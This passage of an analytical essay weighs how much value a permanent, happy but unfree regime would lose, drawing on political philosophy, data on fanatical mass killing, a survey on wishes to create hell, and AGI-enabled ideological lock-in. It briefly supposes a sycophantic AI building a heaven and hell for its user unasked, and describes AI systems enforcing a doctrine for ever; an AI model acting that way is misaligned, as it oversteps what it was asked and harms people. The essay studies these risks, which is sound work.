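Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, goes further and claims that the universe is better for containing beings who recognize their own worth. His main example is Klara, the devoted robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly die to make her owner's life slightly better. Schwitzgebel asks readers to imagine such a being changed only so that she sees that she matters as much as anyone else. If that seems an improvement apart from its consequences, then self-respect has some value apart from happiness. He concedes that the argument has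 no force for people who don't share the intuition, and that a world full of delighted AI slaves is probably good by classical utilitarian standards.

The regime's human subjects are in a similar but milder position. Every society teaches children its values, but a free one lets them reject those values when they grow up. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, want AIs to have a similar freedom to explore values other than the ones we might impose. The example regime denies this freedom to both humans and AIs.

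### Living under a kind ruler

Suppose the regime relaxes as OscarD hopes and lets people say and do almost anything short of violence. OscarD doubts that free speech adds much to people's lives if it can't change anything. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains why such people might not be free at all.

For Thomas Hobbes, an obstacle makes you unfree only if it stops you from doing what you want. Philip Pettit rejects this view, citing Isaiah Berlin's objection that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. The objection also applies to a state that designs its people to want only what it allows. Berlin thought that freedom requires every option to be open, including the ones you don't want. Pettit adds that no one must have the power to close them.

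Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of the tradition's standard examples, a group of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom just means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves have a good deal of it, which many people find hard to believe. In Pettit's terms, they lack non-domination. His test for non-domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to someone with power over them.

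A permanent world ruler's subjects would fail this test badly, however kind she was. Pettit thinks domination is worse when the power behind it is lasting and easy to use. The ruler's power would last forever and be extremely easy to use, and her subjects would have nowhere else to go.

It is less clear whether people are dominated if the rulers have died and machines enforce their doctrine. Domination, as Pettit describes it, requires an agent who could interfere at will, and machines that follow a fixed text may have no will of their own. But some republican theorists think that past generations can dominate later ones, according to Schmidt and Barrett (2023) in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman denies that today's governments can rule future people, because future people can repeal the laws. Ideological lock-in would take away that power, so Beckman's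 argument would not apply.

People may also think it matters that a society governs itself. Defenders of democracy more often appeal to fairness and equality than to the influence each person has. If no one has a natural right to rule everyone else, a world ruler wrongs her subjects by deciding for them, even when she decides well. Individual influence can't be the main reason self-government matters in an electorate of a trillion, because one vote counts for practically nothing.

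Berlin had another reason to distrust a single official ideal. He believed that there are many real goods and that some of them conflict, so no life or society can contain them all. A monk's solitary life of prayer and life in a large, noisy family may both be good, but nobody can fully live both. If the same is true of whole societies, even an excellent doctrine, perfectly carried out, would leave out entire kinds of good. A ruler could preserve some of them by assigning each planet a different way of life. But the inhabitants wouldn't have chosen how they lived, so variety and freedom are separate goods.

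### How much to subtract

A happy but unfree future might lose a great deal of its value or almost none, depending on how these goods count. Suppose the example regime now treats its digital workers so well that it scores 0.8 if only welfare matters, and that it has about 10³¹ subjects, as many as the best feasible future would have. The table uses invented numbers to show how each view would change the score.

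| What matters besides welfare | Assumption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.8 |
| Autonomy, as part of each good life | It makes up a fifth of the best life, and the subjects have none | 0.64 |
| Domination, as a harm to each person | It takes away 0.3, where the best life is worth 1 | 0.5 |
| Self-government, as a good of the civilization as a whole | It is worth as much as a billion good lives | 0.8 |
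| Variety | The best future has a hundred equally good ways of life, and the regime has one | 0.08 |
| Autonomy, as a condition of any value | A happy life without it is worth nothing | 0 |

The score for variety assumes that the value of each way of life grows with the square root of the resources devoted to it. A hundred ways of life that each get a hundredth of the resources are then worth 100 × √(1/100) = 10 in total, while one way of life with all the resources is worth 1, so the regime gets a tenth of its former score. But if a second galaxy of people living in the same way is worth as much as the first, variety has no value of its own and the regime's score does not fall.

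Self-government makes no visible difference in the table because it counts only once, however many people there are. Schmidt and Barrett raise a similar puzzle about justice, since people don't normally call a large country more just than a small one because more people live there. A good that doesn't grow with the population will hardly matter on a linear view of the far future. It could still matter a lot on a view with a low ceiling, where extra lives soon stop adding much.

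Freedom may be different, because each person can have it or lack it. Schmidt and Barrett note that many recent liberal and republican theorists treat it as a good that comes in degrees and that institutions can promote. On that view, a future with more people has more freedom to lose. But if freedom is merely the absence of something bad, an empty universe is as good in this respect as one where everyone is free. Libertarians tend to see freedom as a limit on what others may do to you. From their view, we might conclude that the regime acts wrongly, but not how much worse it makes the future.

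Welfarists, who think that only wellbeing matters in itself, can reply that political values should give way when the stakes are high enough. Schmidt and Barrett set out one such argument, that consequences largely settle which institutions we should choose when an enormous amount of value is at stake, as it is in the long-term future. They cite the philosopher John Halstead, who argues that under nearly all the main theories of democracy, we should give up a fair procedure if keeping it would lead to a much worse result.

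This may be a good reason to care less about procedures, but it doesn't show that freedom should count for less than happiness. If the huge number of future people raises the stakes for their happiness, it does the same for their freedom.

A better welfarist reply is that people want freedom because it usually makes their lives go better. Schmidt and Barrett cite evidence that freer societies are happier on the whole, although freer societies also tend to be richer. In real life, unfree people are often poor and frightened too, so it's hard to imagine unfreedom on its own. Perhaps we recoil from the happy but unfree future because we picture the tyrannies we know. If so, once we accept that the people in that future are safe and happy, their lack of freedom doesn't make it any worse.

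Schwitzgebel's thought experiment tries to avoid this problem by changing only the servant's self-respect, not her happiness. People who still think the change makes the world better have some reason to reject the welfarist reply. Other thought experiments provide weaker support. In a passage that rgb quotes on the EA Forum, Lucius Caviola imagines that we genetically engineer people to want to be our servants, and observes that this would feel wrong even if they were happy. But that feeling may be about what we did to them rather than how good their lives are.

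People who value freedom for its own sake can roughly estimate how much by asking how many years of life they would give up for it. Someone who finds 80 years of freedom as good as 100 equally happy years under a kind master values freedom at about a fifth of a good life. Hardly anyone would give up 99 of the 100 years. If most people's answers are nearer to 20 years than to 99, losing freedom lowers the future's score much less than the regime's original neglect of its digital workers, which on a linear view divided the score by a hundred.

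Unfreedom alone would make such a future worse than extinction only if it outweighed everything good in the subjects' lives. Even Bales doesn't claim that it does. He discusses the philosopher Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, and agrees with Kavka that this would be wrong even if the child were better off living as a slave than never existing.

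## When such a future would be worse than none

On most moral views, a future with a contented but unfree population would still be better than no future. A future would be worse than none only if its suffering outweighed the good in it. That could happen because the rulers value suffering for its own sake, because they want something that produces suffering as a by-product, or because someone carries out a threat. The last is mainly a danger while rival powers remain.

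Indifference is enough to produce suffering as a by-product. The value of the example regime's future would fall below 0 if each digital worker's life were slightly bad, even if nobody in the state wished the workers harm. Similarly, people keep buying cheap chicken even though they don't want the birds to suffer.

In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader argued that this kind of suffering is the greater danger, because people who love untouched nature may preserve the enormous suffering of wild animals along with it. One of the researchers replied that nature lovers don't want the animals to suffer and might accept a forest that stayed beautiful but had much less suffering in it.

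A permanent ruler with even a faint dislike of suffering would spare the animals or the digital workers if doing so took very few resources. A ruler who thought the suffering was good would refuse, however easy it was to prevent. She would also try to make it intense, whereas a state that wants work from its digital minds has some reason to avoid pain that distracts them. Indifference is probably far more common among rulers than deliberate cruelty, but cruelty would be much worse for each victim.

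### Why intentions matter more as technology improves

Althaus and co-authors attribute the roughly 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward to delusional theories of farming rather than a wish to kill. Better technology has greatly reduced deaths from hunger and infectious disease since 1800, and it may eventually prevent most unintended suffering.

The value of such a future would depend on the rulers' terminal values, meaning what they want for its own sake. Incompetence holds back cruel rulers as well as kind ones, so a cruel ruler with excellent technology could do far more harm than Hitler or Stalin did.

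For this reason, Althaus and co-authors count only intentional killing as historical evidence of what future rulers might do. A famine that a government causes by mistake reveals little about what it would choose if it made no mistakes. It may still reveal indifference. Colonial rule and laissez-faire economics worsened famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million people. Officials who let people starve for the sake of an economic theory may not want anyone to suffer, but their values produce suffering as a by-product.

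### The worst killings since 1800

An ideological fanatic, as Althaus and co-authors use the term, is absolutely certain of a doctrine, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and will use any means to win. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the 1970s, expressed this certainty in a slogan that their organization could not make mistakes. The "them" might be Jews, class enemies or the servants of Satan. These traits come in degrees, and the most dangerous movements have all of them to a high degree. Strong moral conviction alone doesn't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King had it, but he stayed open to evidence and rejected violence.

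The researchers compiled a list of 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths, for a total of 266 million. The ten worst account for 181 million. They judged that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of these, including the killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Taiping Rebellion, in which a self-proclaimed messiah's followers waged holy war in nineteenth-century China. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold II's rule of the Congo. The breakdown below covers only episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the total.

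| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| *By type of regime* | | |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | | under 3% |
| *By motive* | | |
| Fanatical actors under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |

The death tolls are very uncertain. Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) estimates that such episodes have killed between 80 million and 200 million people since 1900. Althaus and co-authors put the Taiping Rebellion's death toll at over 20 million, while Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) cites an estimate of 70 million casualties. If all those casualties were deaths, the fanatical share would rise to about 74%.

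The choice of episodes could matter more. The researchers count the Second World War as three episodes, and they leave out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades because most of those deaths came before 1800. They include the famine in Soviet Ukraine, which Stalin seems to have deliberately made worse, but not the Great Leap Forward. For some nineteenth-century episodes they include deaths from disease and hunger, because the records are too poor to separate them from killings. If they adjusted for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably enter the top ten, and the number of fanatical episodes in it would fall from eight to seven.

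Counting the famines in British India as caused by a democracy would raise the democratic share to roughly a tenth. But Britain was only partly democratic at the time, and Indians could not vote in its elections. The democratic share is also low partly because few people lived in democracies for much of the period.

One critic thought the method was circular, since it selects intentional killings and then finds fanatics behind them. The researchers replied that governments also kill deliberately for land, resources or strategic advantage, and that two of the ten worst episodes fit that description. This is a fair answer, but readiness to use violence is part of the definition of fanaticism, so a movement that has killed millions is more likely to be called fanatical. This objection is weaker for Hitler and Lenin, who advocated extreme violence in print years before they took power. A stronger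 test would also rate movements that held similar views but never killed many people.

Another reader pointed out that the Mongols conquered much of Asia without thinking their enemies were evil, and blamed such atrocities on imbalances of power. Althaus and co-authors answered that a mere conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer for ever and would be open to compromise. That seems right when judging which futures are worse than none, because a conqueror who already owns everything has no further reason to kill.

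But this also limits what we can learn from death tolls. Dead victims no longer suffer, so a regime could exterminate its enemies, monstrous as that would be, and the future's value could still be above 0. Cruelty could bring it below 0 only if the regime kept victims alive. Torture in Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng is therefore more relevant evidence. Much of it served to extract information or frighten other people, but Althaus and co-authors think the cruelty often went beyond what those purposes required.

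A ruler nobody could challenge would have little use for confessions or deterrence, and less reason for what Leader Maynard's subtitle calls "radicalized security politics". So the past cruelty most relevant to judging a permanent regime is the cruelty that served no practical purpose.

### Sadists and believers in punishment

Some rulers may enjoy hurting people. Psychologists class sadism as a "dark" personality trait, along with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Althaus and co-authors call people with high levels of these traits malevolent. They think the leaders of fanatical movements are almost always malevolent, and name Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot as examples. The followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty.

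A malevolent ruler without an ideology, like a merely selfish one, might do less harm over the long run than a sincere believer, because he would be easier to satisfy or buy off. Many people with dark traits also seem to wish they didn't have them, whereas a believer in punishment might still endorse it after long reflection. A sadist can also be a believer, and his ideology then gives him an excuse for his cruelty and millions of people willing to help.

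Retributivism is the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself, whether or not it prevents further crimes. Most people have partly retributive feelings, but they usually want punishment only for serious wrongdoers and don't want it to be extreme or endless. A fanatic may drop both limits because he thinks everyone who rejects his doctrine is guilty and beyond reform.

Competition between believers can make this worse. During the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution, people tried to prove their loyalty by being more extreme than their comrades. In a future movement like this, somebody who proposed executing heretics rather than torturing them for ever might look like a traitor. The movement could also keep widening its definition of an enemy so that it never ran out of people to punish. Some believers might even hurt themselves and their own side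 because they thought suffering purified them.

Eternal punishment is a familiar religious idea. In a Pew Research Center survey, 53% of Americans pictured hell as a place of psychological and physical suffering (Christianity Today, 2021). Believing that God punishes people is very different from wanting to punish them oneself. Althaus and co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and they expect most believers would call the idea blasphemous. Many Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the damned will cease to exist.

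They fear that a confused or sadistic ruler might use advanced AI to make scripture literally true. Without being asked, a sycophantic AI might even build the heaven and hell its user expected. They admit that this is very speculative. The wish to punish does not depend on religion. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for his compassionate view of human behaviour, has described a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive in constant agony, though he would never want to act on it.

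### How many people want a hell

Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how common such wishes are. They analysed the answers of only the 1,084 (about 35%) who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age, and met one further condition. They had asked what percentage of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, separately, what percentage deserves unbearable pain for ever, and they excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

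The main question asked whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering for ever. To count as "consistent and concerning", a participant had to do all of the following:

- agree with the statement, choosing at least 5 on a 7-point scale
- choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain
- say that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain for ever

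Between 11% and 14% of participants in the US, the UK and Pakistan met this standard, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The researchers also asked whether participants wanted a system that made people who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever, and whether they would create one themselves. With the same additional conditions, the shares were 7–11% in the first group of countries and 16–24% in the second.

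Far fewer people met the extra conditions. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% also thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Many people had evidently answered carelessly or hadn't thought the question through. Just 13% of the Pakistani participants passed all the checks, the lowest rate of any country.

In one table, a quarter of Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal, unbearable pain. A reader suspected that many of them had answered at random, and the researchers explained that the table included people who had failed the checks. Among those who passed, a quarter gave a figure of at least 10%.

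The reader wasn't fully satisfied, because if Chinese participants had been less careful on average, some careless answers had probably survived the filtering. The researchers replied that people clicking at random would rarely meet the strict standard, and that the main results held even without the attention checks. They hadn't recorded how long participants spent on each question, so they couldn't use speed to identify careless answers.

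Random clicking could explain some of the results but, by a rough calculation, not most of them. Three of the seven answers to the hell question count as agreement, "Forever" was one of eleven options, and almost every position on the percentage slider was at least 1%. Someone who answered at random would meet the standard about 4% of the time (3/7 × 1/11). However, people who tend to agree with any statement and choose the most extreme option would meet it much more often.

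Participants found the survey online and were not a representative sample of their countries, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. Even people who answered carefully may have wanted hell to exist as a deterrent, or merely meant that they strongly disliked evil people. Agreement with the hell statement correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25) and slightly more strongly with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

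The results are good evidence that the wish to build a hell isn't vanishingly rare, but they don't show that one ruler in ten would build one. Most people would probably hesitate if they had to watch the result. However, Althaus and co-authors warn that powerful AI could make carrying out such a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey.

### If 1% of resources went to punishment

Suppose a regime devotes 1% of its resources to punishment and uses the other 99% as before. Let *q* be its score without the punishment. Let *w* be the weight of suffering, so that one unit of resources spent on punishment cancels out *w* units put to the best possible use. On a linear view, the new score is 0.99*q* − 0.01*w*.

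Under symmetric weighting, *w* is 1, so a unit of resources used for punishment is as bad as a unit used for the best lives is good. The table also shows the scores when suffering counts 10 or 100 times as much.

| Regime before the punishment | *w* = 1 | *w* = 10 | *w* = 100 | Falls below 0 if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal in every other way (1) | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 | 99 |
| Digital workers have good lives (0.8) | 0.78 | 0.69 | −0.21 | 79 |
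| Digital workers have neutral lives (0.01) | −0.0001 | −0.09 | −0.99 | 0.99 |

With symmetric weighting, deliberate punishment hardly lowers the value of an otherwise excellent regime, but it can outweigh the little good in a future that wastes most of its potential. The example regime with neutral digital workers falls just below 0 because it devotes about as much to punishment as to good lives.

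*w* might be much higher than 1 for two reasons. The same resources might produce far more intense pain than pleasure, though nobody knows whether this is true of digital minds. Or suffering might matter more than happiness of the same intensity. You can test your own view by asking how many days of the best possible life would make up for a day of the worst possible torture. If a day of each takes the same resources and your answer is more than 99, even the otherwise ideal regime is worse than extinction. Some people would say that no number of days is enough, and on their view any torture at all would make the regime worse than extinction.

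The example also assumes that the number of people punished grows with the population. If the regime eventually had 10³¹ subjects, 1% would be 10²⁹ people. Suppose the rulers instead kept 1% of everyone alive today, about 80 million people, in agony forever. This would be an atrocity beyond anything in history. But the victims would be less than one part in 10²³ of the eventual population, so on a linear view the score would barely change, even with suffering weighted at 100.

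On a linear view, a doctrine that only demanded revenge for particular crimes would be unlikely to make the future's total value negative. A doctrine that condemned a fixed share of every generation, or made endless copies of its enemies' minds to punish, could do so. On bounded views that count good and bad separately, far less punishment might be enough.

Dividing power wouldn't necessarily reduce this danger. Althaus and co-authors think fanatics might permanently hold a small part of the universe while other powers leave them alone, perhaps because those powers would lose too much by invading. Fanatics certain to control 1% of all resources would inflict the same expected amount of punishment as fanatics with a 1% chance of controlling everything, if both spent the same share of their resources on punishment.

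### How far this applies to actual regimes

Althaus and co-authors identify only three authoritarian states whose governments are clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these states have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output, and Althaus and co-authors think it is nearly impossible for them to catch up in AI. But these states could still steal the technology, or fanatics could take over a more powerful country, as the Nazis did in Germany, where less than 25 years passed between the founding of their party and the Holocaust.

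The researchers guess, mainly from surveys about support for ideological violence, that 500 million to 1 billion people hold fanatical views. They stress that the number depends heavily on which views count as fanatical.

They describe China's government as authoritarian and hostile to democracy, but also as pragmatic, secular and far less fanatical than in Mao's time. They suspect that most Communist Party members are careerists, and cite a Pew analysis in which 40% of members believed in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. China was in the higher group in their survey on hell, but a doubtful online sample of the public is weak evidence of what the country's leaders want. If a future under the Chinese Communist Party fell below 0, neglect of animals or digital minds seems a more likely cause than a wish for eternal punishment.

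Other critics objected that the focus on fanatics treats liberal states too leniently. One of them, an Indonesian sociologist, argued that people who see their own ideology as rational and universal can also support mass murder. The sociologist cited Indonesia's anti-communist purges of 1965–66, which killed 500,000 to 1 million people and which the United States encouraged and supported with intelligence.

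One of the researchers called the massacres horrible, but blamed them on a fanatical anti-communism that betrayed liberal principles. Another reader replied that communists can likewise say Stalin betrayed communism. The researcher thought the cases differed because Leninism openly calls for concentrating power and crushing class enemies, whereas American officials had to hide their actions from Congress and the public.

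That difference matters, but if every crime committed for a liberal cause counts as fanaticism, no such crime could be evidence against the theory. It is safer to judge a regime by how it treats the people it considers enemies than by the name of its doctrine.

The example regime is certain that its doctrine is right, but it needn't think anyone is evil, so it may have nobody it wants to punish. Its doctrine could even ban deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being, a ban that Althaus and co-authors consider perhaps the most important law for any lasting constitution. But even if the rulers applied the ban to their digital workers, it wouldn't cover suffering the rulers caused through indifference.

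## How long the ideology's hold would have to last

The example regime's scores are for a future in which its doctrine stays in force throughout. If the regime fell after a few centuries and left no permanent damage, almost all of the loss would disappear.

The total loss is how much worse the regime makes each year, multiplied by the number of years it lasts, plus the harm from anything it does that later people can't undo. Suppose humanity has a billion years ahead of it, all equally important, and the regime wastes 500 of them completely. That is half a millionth of the future, so the score falls by at most 0.0000005.

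Those 500 years look tiny only in comparison with everything that could come afterwards. With eight billion people alive at a time, they would contain four trillion years of human life, and the people who lived through them would hardly consider them insignificant.

### A 1% chance of ending each year

Suppose the regime has a 1% chance of ending each year, perhaps through a revolt or a reforming leader. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then 0.99ⁿ. It has about a 50% chance of lasting 69 years, roughly as long as the Soviet Union did, and just under a 1% chance of lasting 459 years.

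Making the regime more secure doesn't change this result much. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year, it would last about 1,000 years on average. If the chance were one in a million, it would last about a million years. That would look eternal to everyone living under it, but it is only a thousandth of a billion years.

A regime can hold on for most of the future only if its yearly chance of ending keeps falling towards zero. MacAskill gives the exact condition in a footnote. If *h*(*t*) is the rate at which such regimes end in year *t*, the chance of surviving to year *T* is e^(−∫*h*(*t*)d*t*), with the integral running up to *T*. The regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if that integral stays finite, which requires *h* to fall faster than 1/*t*.

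The table compares three regimes that have each survived for 100 years and have a 1% yearly chance of ending at that point.

| Yearly chance of ending after year 100 | Chance of reaching year 1,000 | Chance of reaching year one billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | about 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Falls as 1/*t* | 10% | one in ten million |
| Falls as 100/*t*² | 41% | 37% |

A regime might reach the last row by using each period of security to prepare for the next, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government might be secure for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Passing a billion years would take 27 such steps. If each step had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of completing them all would be about 6%. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at every step, the chance of completing them all would be about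 81%. The rulers would therefore have to keep rapidly improving their ability to hold power.

Nobody knows which row would describe a real regime, but even a small chance of permanence greatly raises the expected duration. Suppose a regime has a 99.9% chance of lasting about a century and a 0.1% chance of lasting the full billion years. Its expected duration is then about a million years, nearly all of it from the 0.1% chance. Someone who wants to ignore permanent regimes has to think them extremely unlikely, and it's hard to justify that much confidence about technology that doesn't exist yet.

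### How a regime could stop changing

Holden Karnofsky believes AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he once called this claim one of the weakest points in his case for the importance of this century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he described his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said he had no in-depth technical report to support it.

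In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in much more detail that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

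One obstacle to an ideology lasting is that people reinterpret its texts. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never saw. A regime with AGI could store a whole mind that understood its founders' views, and consult it whenever a new question came up. The regime could also keep many copies of that mind and compare them to correct errors. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of being wrong about some detail, a majority of three copies would be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of eleven would be wrong less than once in a billion.

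The regime would also need loyal staff. Human soldiers and officials have interests of their own, but AI systems built to serve the doctrine could replace them. This assumes the regime can make AI systems do what it wants, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Finnveden and co-authors think AI of roughly human ability could be enough to keep an institution stable, and such AI should be easier to control than superintelligence.

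Loyal AI systems might still change their values as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each difficult decision. It could also show the evidence to several copies in different orders and see whether they agreed. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the regime could withhold it from them. Finnveden and co-authors are less sure that a regime could prevent this drift than that it could store information, because they can't rule out every possible cause of drift.

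They also consider whether all institutions that do enough philosophy end up with similar values. If so, only institutions that refused to do some kinds of philosophy could keep different ones. The example regime already forbids open inquiry into values. This rule does the most to keep the regime's mistakes in place, and it would also help the regime last.

Rebellions and natural disasters look easier to deal with. A regime with more loyal AI systems than subjects could watch everyone. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten human civilization mainly by blocking sunlight, and nuclear-powered machines could operate without it. Alien civilizations might eventually interfere, but probably not for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and co-authors think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

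Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds several ways in which values could last. Rulers might live forever. They might also copy their own minds. If the technology had existed, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A state could design new generations to share its values, and believers could edit their own minds so that no evidence would change their beliefs. Eventually there might be no important inventions left to upset the balance of power.

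Ending death might matter mainly for rulers who have already dealt with rivals and rebels, because death could be the main threat left to them. Finnveden and co-authors cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways. But Caplan's argument about succession concerned regimes like those of Stalin and Mao, who both died in office and were much more secure than the average dictator.

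### Choices that outlast the regime

A regime that lasted only 500 years could still determine most of the future if it settled space during that time. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system.

MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy within reach. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. People who overthrew the regime a century after the launch couldn't catch these ships, because their own would arrive about a century later.

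The late arrivals might not be able to take the star systems by force either. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, though he isn't confident. A defender could see an attack coming across many light years. It could also surround its system with dust, which would cause violent explosions if anything hit it at close to the speed of light, or threaten to destroy its own resources, leaving the attacker nothing to win.

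Control of territory wouldn't necessarily fix the settlers' values, because ideas can spread without conquest. In MacAskill's description, the machines build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, so a new government on Earth could tell them to abandon the old doctrine. This could work if the old regime had built them to follow Earth's government, but they would ignore the message if it had built them to follow the doctrine whatever happened on Earth.

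Forbidding space settlement for 500 years would do far less lasting harm. The universe's expansion carries a few galaxies beyond reach each year, so the delay would put about 2,000 of the roughly 20 billion now reachable out of reach, or one ten-millionth. On a linear view of value, a regime that kept everyone at home and then collapsed would be much better than one that quickly spread its mistakes across the universe.

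### Whether doctrines last

China's recent history is a good reason to doubt that any doctrine will last. The last emperor abdicated in 1912. Mao's Communists took power in 1949 and began abolishing private ownership of farms and factories, but Deng started to reverse that policy less than 30 years later. In 2002, the Communist Party, which was founded to overthrow capitalists, changed its rules to admit private business owners. Under Xi Jinping, it has tightened ideological control again. Anyone who estimated the value of a Chinese-led future in 1960 by assuming that Mao's doctrine would last would have been badly wrong by 1980, even though the same party was still in power.

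A ruling party that changed its doctrine this much every 30 years would have about 17 doctrines in 500 years. It might stay in power permanently without keeping any set of values for long. The example regime's score of 0.01 would then apply only until the regime changed its mind about digital workers.

The main reply is that the pressures Caplan identified, new leaders and the example of richer countries, would disappear in a world state with undying rulers or AI enforcement. Past changes are therefore weak evidence about a regime that has the technology to prevent change and wants to use it.

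Rulers might not want to make their ideology permanent, though. Deng would have had little reason to lock in Mao's doctrine, and a pragmatic leader may prefer to keep some options open. Finnveden and co-authors accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goal they could never change. In its essay, Forethought replies that rulers have often tried to eliminate rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. This shows that rulers want to destroy competing values and sometimes succeed. It is weaker evidence that they would bind themselves to their own values permanently, and Catholicism itself has changed a good deal since then.

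Frequent ideological change may also raise the risk that one ideology displaces all the others. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, the host Toby Tremlett compared ideologies to balls drawn from a bag. People can hold any number of white balls, but whoever draws a black one has to drop all the others. The black balls are ideologies that tolerate no rivals and try to expand. Even if black balls are rare, people who keep drawing will eventually draw one.

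People have managed to abandon harmful ideologies in the past, as Germany did with Nazism after losing the war. The danger is greater once a regime can make its doctrine permanent. Doctrines would then keep changing only until the followers of one were both able and willing to stop further change. There is no reason to expect that doctrine to be the best of the series, and some reason to expect it to be unusually dogmatic.

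In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised the broader doubt that efforts to improve a society's values may well "wash out" over time, because values can change again, whereas extinction is permanent. He made an exception for an event that locked values in. MacAskill replied that such an event is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, because AGI could enforce institutions and the first owners of star systems could probably keep them. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

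They disagreed about how likely lock-in is, not about whether values would last without it. Another participant, the AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John, had supposed that the best attainable future is a thousand times better than the one we should expect by default. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, asked him why merely surviving now would mean losing that extra value forever. John admitted that his figure was arbitrary. Colbourn's question applies to the example regime too, because a bad doctrine causes a permanent loss only if something stops later people from replacing it.

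A temporary regime could still influence a later lock-in, which MacAskill called a "billiards dynamic". If the example regime fell shortly before its successors divided up the galaxies, those successors would have grown up under its doctrine. They might reject its god and its censorship but still assume that digital workers were tools.

Small differences could matter as much as large ones by then. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, noted that extinction either happens or doesn't, whereas values can vary by degrees, so it may be easier to make a small change to values that are about to become permanent. Adding a clause that requires good lives for digital workers could raise a permanent regime's score on a linear view from 0.01 to near 1.

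### 500 years or for ever

Suppose the example regime scores 0.01 if it is permanent, and its replacement would score 0.5 (an invented figure). On a linear view, the regime's score then depends mainly on what it leaves behind.

| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| The regime falls after 500 years and leaves nothing permanent | just under 0.5 |
| It forbids settlement for 500 years, then falls | just under 0.5 |
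| It falls after 500 years, but its machines keep half the reachable star systems for ever | 0.255 |
| It falls after 500 years, but its machines keep nearly all of them | about 0.01 |
| It never falls | 0.01 |

If the regime also spent 1% of its resources on punishment, and suffering counted ten times as much as happiness, a permanent hold would score −0.09, while a 500-year hold with no lasting effects would still score just under 0.5.

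These gaps depend on the successor being better. If the next society also neglected its digital workers and scored 0.01, the timing of the regime's fall would not affect the score. Duration also matters little on a view with a low ceiling and joint counting, where even the permanent regime scored near 1.

If the successor has a value of 0.5, a 500-year hold with no lasting effects loses about 0.00000025 of value, while a permanent hold loses 0.49. A 1% chance of a permanent hold therefore has an expected loss about 20,000 times that of a certain 500-year hold.

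## Comparison with extinction and with rule by a misaligned AI

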